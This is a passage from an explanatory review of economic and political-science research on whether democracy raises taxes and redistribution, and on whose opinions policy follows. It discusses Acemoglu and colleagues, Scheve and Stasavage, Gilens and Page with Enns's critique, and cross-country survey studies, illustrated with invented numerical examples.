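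Acemoglu and colleagues objected that democracies differ from other countries in too many ways for such a comparison to mean much. They instead asked whether a country's taxes rose after it became a democracy, relative to other countries over the same years. Their panel covers 184 countries from 1960 to 2010, though fewer have tax data. They classified each country as a democracy or not in each year, mainly from the widely used Freedom House and Polity ratings of political rights.

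Five years after a country became a democracy, its tax revenue as a share of GDP was about 11.7% higher. About 27% of any change in the tax share carried over from one five-year period to the next, so the effect built up:

11.7% / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 16%.

The 16% increase is relative to the existing tax share, so a country that collected 16% of GDP in taxes would end up collecting about 18.5% after democratizing. Other methods gave long-run effects of between 15% and 26%, though one estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Taxes did not move unusually before democratization and peaked about 15 years after it, which makes it less likely that rising taxes led to democracy. School enrolment also rose, so at least some of the money probably paid for public services.

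The estimates for inequality were much less clear. In one of them, democracy lowered the after-tax Gini coefficient by 0.020 in the first five years, with a standard error of 0.016. Most of the others also showed a fall, but none of the main estimates for after-tax inequality was reliable.

This result does not prove that the rich kept the money, because the data could easily miss the whole effect of a tax rise on inequality even if no elite had interfered. If a government raised taxes from 16% to 18.5% of GDP and shared the extra revenue equally, a Gini coefficient of 0.40 would fall by only about 0.012, which is less than the standard error. Data on inequality are also poorer than data on taxes.

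### Where democracy made incomes less equal

Differences between countries are better evidence about capture than the average effect of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy tended to raise inequality where land ownership had been concentrated. Their estimates imply that it would raise the after-tax Gini coefficient by between 0.007 and 0.024 in a country with land as unequally distributed as in Myanmar, the most extreme case among the non-democracies in their data. They interpret this as partial capture by landowners. But democracy raised taxes only moderately less in such countries than elsewhere, so landowners would have had to protect themselves mostly by other means, such as rules that hold down wages. Countries with concentrated land also differ from others in their crops, colonial history and industry, any of which could have affected inequality.

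In the tax model, democracy should raise taxes most where the rich are furthest ahead of everyone else, because the median voter has most to gain there. But in the data, taxes rose less where the top tenth had been richest relative to the bottom half. This is consistent with a richer elite having more to lose from higher taxes and spending more to prevent them.

In countries where the poor had been relatively close to the middle class in income, democracy also raised inequality after taxes, but not before them. Taxes rose more in these countries too. The modified version of Director's Law predicts this, because a middle class that gains control of the budget can take more from the poor when the poor have more. The same caution applies to all these patterns. Acemoglu and colleagues tried several other characteristics, such as ethnic divisions and constitutional limits on redistribution, and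 found little, and with enough attempts some patterns will appear by chance.

The average can also hide opposite effects that offset each other. Dorsch and Maarek (2019), in *Democratization and the Conditional Dynamics of Income Distribution*, point out that dictatorships have governed both very equal and very unequal countries. They found that equal autocracies became more unequal after democratization, while highly unequal ones became more equal.

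Most of the change in inequality that Dorsch and Maarek found after democratization came from incomes before taxes and transfers. The median-voter rule predicts changes in the budget, so their study supports it only in part, even where inequality fell. Wages and profits may have changed because new governments opened markets or lifted controls on labour. Extreme levels of inequality also tend to move back towards the average whether or not a country changes its government, and errors in the inequality data would exaggerate this movement. Dorsch and Maarek used two methods to isolate the effect of democratization, but their result depends on how well these methods rule out this tendency.

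Bahamonde and Trasberg (2021), in *Inclusive institutions, unequal outcomes*, studied 126 countries between 1970 and 2013 and found that inequality rose over time in democracies with capable states. They measured state capacity by how regularly a country had carried out censuses. One would expect the opposite, since officials who can find and tax income should make democracy more equalising. Their explanation is that such countries attract foreign investors and develop large financial sectors, both of which raise the highest incomes, and that corporate and financial elites can then press for lower taxes. The first part of this explanation does not depend on elite capture, since secure property and reliable courts would attract investment even if the median voter set every tax.

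### War and taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that mass war explains high taxes on the rich better than democracy does. Their articles from 2010 and 2012 and their 2016 book, *Taxing the Rich*, follow rich countries over two centuries. They found no clear connection between democracy and how progressive taxes were or how heavily governments taxed capital, but top tax rates rose steeply in countries that mobilised large armies. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, with little change in who could vote for president.

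Their explanation is that war changes what people consider a fair tax. When a government conscripts the young and poor to fight while factory owners profit from war orders, people who would normally accept equal tax rates can argue that the rich should make a sacrifice too. This differs from both the median-voter and elite-capture rules, because the median voter's income and power stay the same while their idea of a fair tax changes.

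The effects of war and of a wider franchise on top tax rates are difficult to separate, because several countries extended the vote during or just after a world war, as Britain did in 1918. Neutral countries help to separate them. Sweden, for example, stayed out of the First World War but still gave almost every adult an equal vote in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage found that top tax rates rose much less in countries that had not mobilised.

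Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, found that war had no effect on taxes after 1960, and that controlling for it did not change the effect of democracy. This is compatible with Scheve and Stasavage's finding, because few countries after 1960 fought wars that conscripted a large share of their population. Scheve and Stasavage's evidence also concerns who pays, whereas the 16% rise is in how much the government collects. A government can raise its top tax rate a great deal without changing total revenue much, because few people pay that rate.

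### What country data cannot separate

The events that make a country democratic can also raise its taxes. A financial crisis, for example, might bring down a dictatorship and force the next government to raise taxes, which would look like an effect of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues still found a link between democracy and higher taxes after controlling for social unrest, education and national income, but they don't claim it is causal. An event that led to both, and that these variables don't capture, would still bias their estimate.

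It is also hard to tell from the results who made the decision. As shown earlier, a constitutional cap and the threat of capital flight can both hold the tax at 10%, and the panel data would be the same in either case. Comparing changes over time doesn't solve this, because it removes each country's lasting features. If an elite controlled a country's budget throughout the period, its influence is removed too, so the most successful cases of capture can't affect the estimates.

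Finally, like the calibrated models, these studies infer what voters want from what they earn. In the surveys that Karabarbounis used, people wanted less redistribution as their incomes rose, but each step up a ten-step income scale made them only about 2% less likely to support it, so going from the bottom to the top would lower support by roughly a fifth. Many poor people therefore oppose redistribution and many rich people favour it, so the person with the median income may want something quite different from the person with the median view.

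## Whose opinions policy follows

Instead of working out what people want from what they earn, researchers can ask them and compare the answers with what governments do.

### Income and political identity

Carroll, Luduvice and Young (2025), in *A Note on Aggregating Preferences for Redistribution*, studied 4,308 Americans whom the General Social Survey interviewed in 2008 or 2021. The survey asked them to place their views on a scale from 1 (the government should reduce income differences between rich and poor) to 7 (it should not concern itself with them). With controls for politics, age, race, education and similar characteristics, people with incomes above about $75,000 answered 0.4 points higher than people with incomes below $40,000. Conservatives who had voted Republican answered 3.5 points higher than liberals who had voted Democratic. High- and low-income respondents gave almost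 identical answers, after controls for politics, on whether people with high incomes pay too much tax.

These results show which characteristic predicts opinions, but not which one causes them. Some people vote Republican because they dislike taxes, so their political identity is partly a measure of the opinion it is used to predict. The top income group also starts at $75,000, so we can learn little about an elite from it.

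Suppose that 41 of the 90 people below the mean in the invented economy oppose redistribution on principle. They and the ten rich people make up 51 of the 100 voters, so the median voter wants no tax and the tax rate is zero. An economist who ranked voters by income would expect a tax of 40% and might conclude that the rich had captured the government. Wrong assumptions about what voters want may therefore explain some of the excess redistribution that calibrated median-voter models predict.

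The rich may be divided too. If five of the ten supported the 40% tax on principle, the other five would together lose 450, less than the 500 that everyone else would gain. They could no longer outbid the majority for control of policy.

Carroll and colleagues think that probabilistic voting is a promising way to model this, because it already includes voters' loyalties unrelated to taxes. But such a model would predict taxes as low as the real ones only if these loyalties varied more among the poor than among the rich, and Carroll and colleagues have no evidence on whether they do.

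### Nearly 1,800 policy questions

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known comparison of opinions with policy. Gilens and Page used 1,779 questions that pollsters had asked Americans between 1981 and 2002 about proposed changes to federal policy. For each question, Gilens had estimated the share of people in favour at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the change took place within four years. He had also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

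The table shows how much a policy's chance of passing rose with each group's support. Gilens and Page call people at the 90th income percentile "affluent".

| Group | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| People with the median income | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that when the affluent and interest groups were neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of passing whether few or most people with the median income supported it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. In their account, average citizens can still get the policies they want, since the affluent often want the same things. The proposals that both the affluent and interest groups opposed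 were usually tax increases, and they rarely passed.

This conclusion requires separating two groups whose opinions are nearly the same. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between support at the 50th and 90th percentiles is 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two always moved together. To separate the groups, Gilens's earlier work kept only questions on which they disagreed, while the 2014 article kept all the questions and corrected for errors in the survey data. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that neither method works.

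### How the poor can seem to have no influence

In a 2012 book, Gilens examined the 723 questions on which support among the poor and the affluent differed by more than ten percentage points. A policy's chance of passing rose with support among the affluent but not with support among the poor. Enns attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of two datasets disappears or reverses when they are combined.

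Four invented policies show how this can happen.

| Policy | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The affluent like policies A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor is 10 points more likely to pass. But across all four, support among the poor seems to make no difference, since the chance of passing averages 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour. More support among the affluent always goes with a higher chance of passing.

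These chances fit two explanations, and the four policies alone can't show which is right. In the first, both groups have equal influence. Each point of support from either group adds a quarter of a point to a policy's chance, and the policies that the affluent like more get an extra 10 points for some other reason, such as support from business. In the second, officials ignore the poor, and each policy's chance is 5 points plus half its support among the affluent.

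Enns tested the argument by simulating data like Gilens's in which both groups had equal influence, then applying Gilens's method to them.

| Data and method | Poor | Affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens's data, his method | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated equal influence, his method | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Gilens's data, balanced | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Simulated influence of the affluent only, balanced | 0.31 | 0.32 |

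In a simulation where the poor had as much influence as the affluent, Gilens's method detected almost none for the poor. Enns then dropped questions until the policies the affluent liked more and the policies the poor liked more had the same spread of support. After that change, the poor appear to have influence in the real data, but they also appear to have it in a simulation where officials ignore them, because their opinions are so similar to those of the affluent. Enns therefore concludes that the data can't show whether officials respond to the poor.

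The method also gives odd results for other groups. Comparing men and women this way suggests that policy ignores or goes against women's wishes, although women are more than half of the electorate. Comparing party supporters suggests that federal policy ignored Democrats and independents for two decades.

Among policies in Gilens's data with the same support from the affluent, those that the affluent liked more than the poor did had about twice the odds of passing. This pattern still needs explaining, and it was one reason Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much. Enns doubts that the pattern benefits the affluent. For example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut in Medicare, the health programme for older people. A better chance of passing that cut would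 hardly serve the wishes of the affluent, since 83% of them opposed it.

Enns's objection is weaker when the question is who gains money. If policies that help the affluent at the expense of the poor pass more easily than policies that do the opposite, the affluent gain, whatever the reason. But Gilens and Page make a different claim, that average citizens' opinions have almost no effect on policy.

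### Correcting for survey error

The paradox doesn't apply directly to the 2014 article, which used all the questions. Without a correction, its method gave results that Gilens and Page considered implausible, including that officials tend to do the opposite of what people with the median income want. They reasoned that a question's wording or that week's news might push the answers of median-income and affluent people in the same direction. Gilens had estimated this shared error by comparing 161 sets of similar questions that pollsters had asked within the same year, and he attributed 17% of the overlap between the two groups to it.

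Enns argues that this estimate is too high, because some of the differences between similar questions come from random sampling or real changes of opinion. The results depend heavily on the choice of correction.

| Correction | Median income | Affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error only, as in the 2014 article | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Random error only | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 |

If researchers correct for random error instead, the estimates give average citizens all the influence and the affluent none. If they make both corrections, the results are absurd. When two groups' opinions are almost identical, the estimates depend on the few small differences between them, and therefore on how much of each difference researchers treat as error.

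Bashir (2015) had already used simulations to argue that the test tended to underestimate the influence of people with the median income by a wide margin. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that even where the middle and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would be if officials represented the middle and ignored the affluent. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, a reply to Gilens, Enns added that a gap in support does not by itself imply unequal representation. If 60% of one group and 75% of the other want a law, passing it satisfies a majority of both.

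Only the estimate for interest groups was stable, at about 0.5 under all three corrections. Their positions have little to do with public opinion, so their influence is easier to separate from the public's. Business groups had more total influence than mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because there were more business groups. These results support the view that organised money affects policy, but they don't show that the rich do as individuals.

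Enns also estimated the influence of the public as a whole and found it at least as large as that of business groups. This doesn't show that policy follows the median voter, because the public's opinions correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent and would predict policy well even if officials listened only to the affluent.

### The very rich

Elite-capture rules are about people far richer than Gilens's affluent group, who are at the 90th income percentile. A household at that percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn together. In the invented economy, the rich are all above the 90th percentile.

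Gilens and Page accept that the affluent are an imperfect stand-in for the rich. They argue that if the two groups hold similar opinions, a better measure would show even more influence for the rich. They cite a survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners were closer to those of the top 10% than to those of the average respondent. But the top 2% are part of the top 10%, and most of them are not multimillionaires.

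In a survey of wealthy people around Chicago, half of whom had more than $7.5 million, the correlation between their opinions and the general public's was 0.67 across 66 questions. The correlation between the median and the affluent is 0.94, so the correlation between the affluent and the very rich could be at most about 0.88. The affluent would then be a better stand-in for the median than for the very rich. The 0.67 and 0.94 come from different sets of questions, so this is a strong indication but not proof.

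Neither side's results therefore show how much influence the very rich have. Gelman finds it hard to believe that political influence doesn't rise a good deal between the 90th and 100th percentiles, and Enns agrees. The polls also can't measure the power to keep a proposal out of public discussion, since pollsters are unlikely to ask about ideas that no one is discussing.

### The same method in Europe

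Researchers repeated Gilens's work in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden and pooled the results, which cover 1,958 questions from 1960 to 2016. Here too, when the middle and the affluent disagreed, a policy's chance of passing rose with support among the affluent but not among the middle. For a given level of middle-income support, a proposal was about nine points more likely to pass if support among the affluent was ten points higher than among the middle.

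Enns's criticisms apply to this work as well, because using the gap (the affluent's support minus the middle's) in place of each group's opinion only rearranges the numbers. If a study estimates an effect of 0.3 for the middle's support and 0.9 for the gap, this is the same as an effect of 0.9 for the affluent's support and −0.6 for the middle's, so officials would again be doing the opposite of what the middle wants.

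Differences between governments are harder to attribute to the method. In Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, the advantage of the affluent was smaller when left-wing parties held more cabinet posts. Norway showed the opposite pattern except on economic and welfare questions, where the difference between left-wing and right-wing governments was clear before 1998 and disappeared afterwards. However, left-wing and right-wing governments may consider different proposals, which could affect the estimates.

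The measured advantage of the affluent was at least as large in these four countries as in the United States, although the four countries redistribute far more. This is possible because the pollsters asked about changes to existing policy. A country with high taxes will still have high taxes if the affluent get the small changes they want.

### Opinions in 93 countries

Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Preferences Matter for Redistribution*, compared levels of redistribution across countries. They used 237,986 responses to the World Values Survey, collected from 1995 to 2014 in 93 countries with about 87% of the world's population. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale between making incomes more equal and having larger income differences as an incentive to work.

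The researchers ranked people within each country by an index of social status that combined income, education and self-reported class. They then averaged the answers within the bottom, middle and top 5%, typically 120 to 140 people per group. They measured redistribution as the percentage by which taxes and transfers reduced the Gini coefficient in about 2015.

The table shows how many percentage points larger this reduction was when a group's average answer was one point more in favour of equality. Standard errors are in brackets. The last column also controls for income per person, population, democracy and inequality before taxes.

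| Group | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 2.3 (1.7) | −2.7 (1.8) |
| Middle 5% | 5.6 (1.4) | −0.7 (2.3) |
| Bottom 5% | 6.6 (0.9) | 6.1 (1.4) |

The wishes of the bottom group predicted redistribution best. Once these were accounted for, the wishes of the middle and top groups did not reliably improve the prediction. Neither rule predicts this result, and few economists expected it. When Maréchal and colleagues asked 140 leading academic economists to guess the result, 45% chose the middle group, 37% the top and 18% the bottom. A sample of 500 Americans gave almost the same answers.

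The pattern was also about as strong in dictatorships as in democracies, so voting alone can't explain it. The researchers found no sign that the poor were more politically active; people at the top were more likely to strike, demonstrate and sign petitions. The poor and the rich also didn't seem to be combining to tax the middle. The researchers' preferred explanation is that redistribution matters most to the poor, who were the most likely to name poverty as their country's most serious problem. Probabilistic voting could produce this result in a democracy if the poor change their vote over taxes more readily than others. In a dictatorship, fear of unrest could have a similar effect.

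The study compares countries at one point in time, so it can't show that redistribution changes when the poor change their minds. Generous benefits could also lead poor people to support redistribution, because they rely on it. Maréchal and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, in which poor people resign themselves to whatever they have, and found no evidence for it. Their test doesn't rule out that people come to value benefits they receive.

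The inequality data are another weakness. The database combines surveys that measure income differently and fills gaps with estimates. The result held without the estimated figures. It was weaker with total taxes as a share of GDP, and the estimate for the bottom group was then not reliably different from the other two.

As in the American data, income groups within a country hold similar opinions. Across countries, the bottom group's average answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the middle group's and 0.54 with the top group's. This makes the groups easier to separate than they were in Gilens's data, but the evidence that the bottom matters more than the middle is still weak. Considered alone, the two groups did not differ reliably in how well their opinions predicted redistribution, and with all the controls the difference was only just statistically significant. The evidence that the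 bottom group's wishes predict redistribution better than the top group's is much stronger.

Even a perfect correlation between taxes and the wishes of the poor would not show that the poor get what they want. Suppose that the poor in three countries want taxes of 40%, 50% and 60%, the rich want 10%, 20% and 10%, and the actual taxes are 10%, 15% and 20%. Taxes rise in step with the wishes of the poor and are uncorrelated with those of the rich, but in every country the tax is much closer to what the rich want. An elite that set taxes but made larger concessions where the poor demanded more could produce this pattern. Such a correlation therefore counts against the simplest kind of elite capture, in which the wishes of the poor make no difference, but not against every kind.

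### When the majority doesn't get its way

Corneo and Neher's *Democratic Redistribution and Rule of the Majority* uses survey data from democracies to compare the level of redistribution with what the median voter says they want, so it does not have to assume that voters care only about money. Most democracies redistributed as much as the median voter wanted, and better-functioning democracies were more likely to do so. But in a non-negligible share, only a minority supported the level of redistribution.

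Corneo and Neher attribute these cases to the way elections combine redistribution with issues of values and rights. Low turnout among the poor did not explain them. Suppose that all 90 people below the mean in the invented economy want the 40% tax, but 41 of them care more about a religious question on which they agree with the party of the rich. That party wins by 51 votes to 49 and sets the tax at zero. The result is the same as in the earlier example, where 41 people opposed redistribution and the median voter got what they wanted, but here the majority loses on taxes.

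The rich didn't have to buy any votes in this example, but the party must care about more than winning. A party that wanted only votes could keep its religious policy and also offer the 40% tax. Donations could be one reason it doesn't, in which case bundling and elite influence would work together.

Politicians' own opinions are another possible reason. Olivera, Breunig and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for redistribution policies among politicians and citizens*, interviewed sitting members of seven parliaments and compared their views with those of representative samples of citizens. Politicians were more divided over redistribution than citizens, even within the same party family. Left-wing members supported redistribution more than their own voters did, especially on inheritance tax, while right-wing and liberal members supported it less than theirs.

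This is hard to reconcile with Downs's model, in which both parties move to the median voter's position. If left-wing governments set a tax of 60% and right-wing ones set 20%, the tax could average 40% over time, which is what the median voter wants, although no government chose that rate. Members of parliament may also vote differently from their survey answers, because party leaders and coalition partners limit what they can do.
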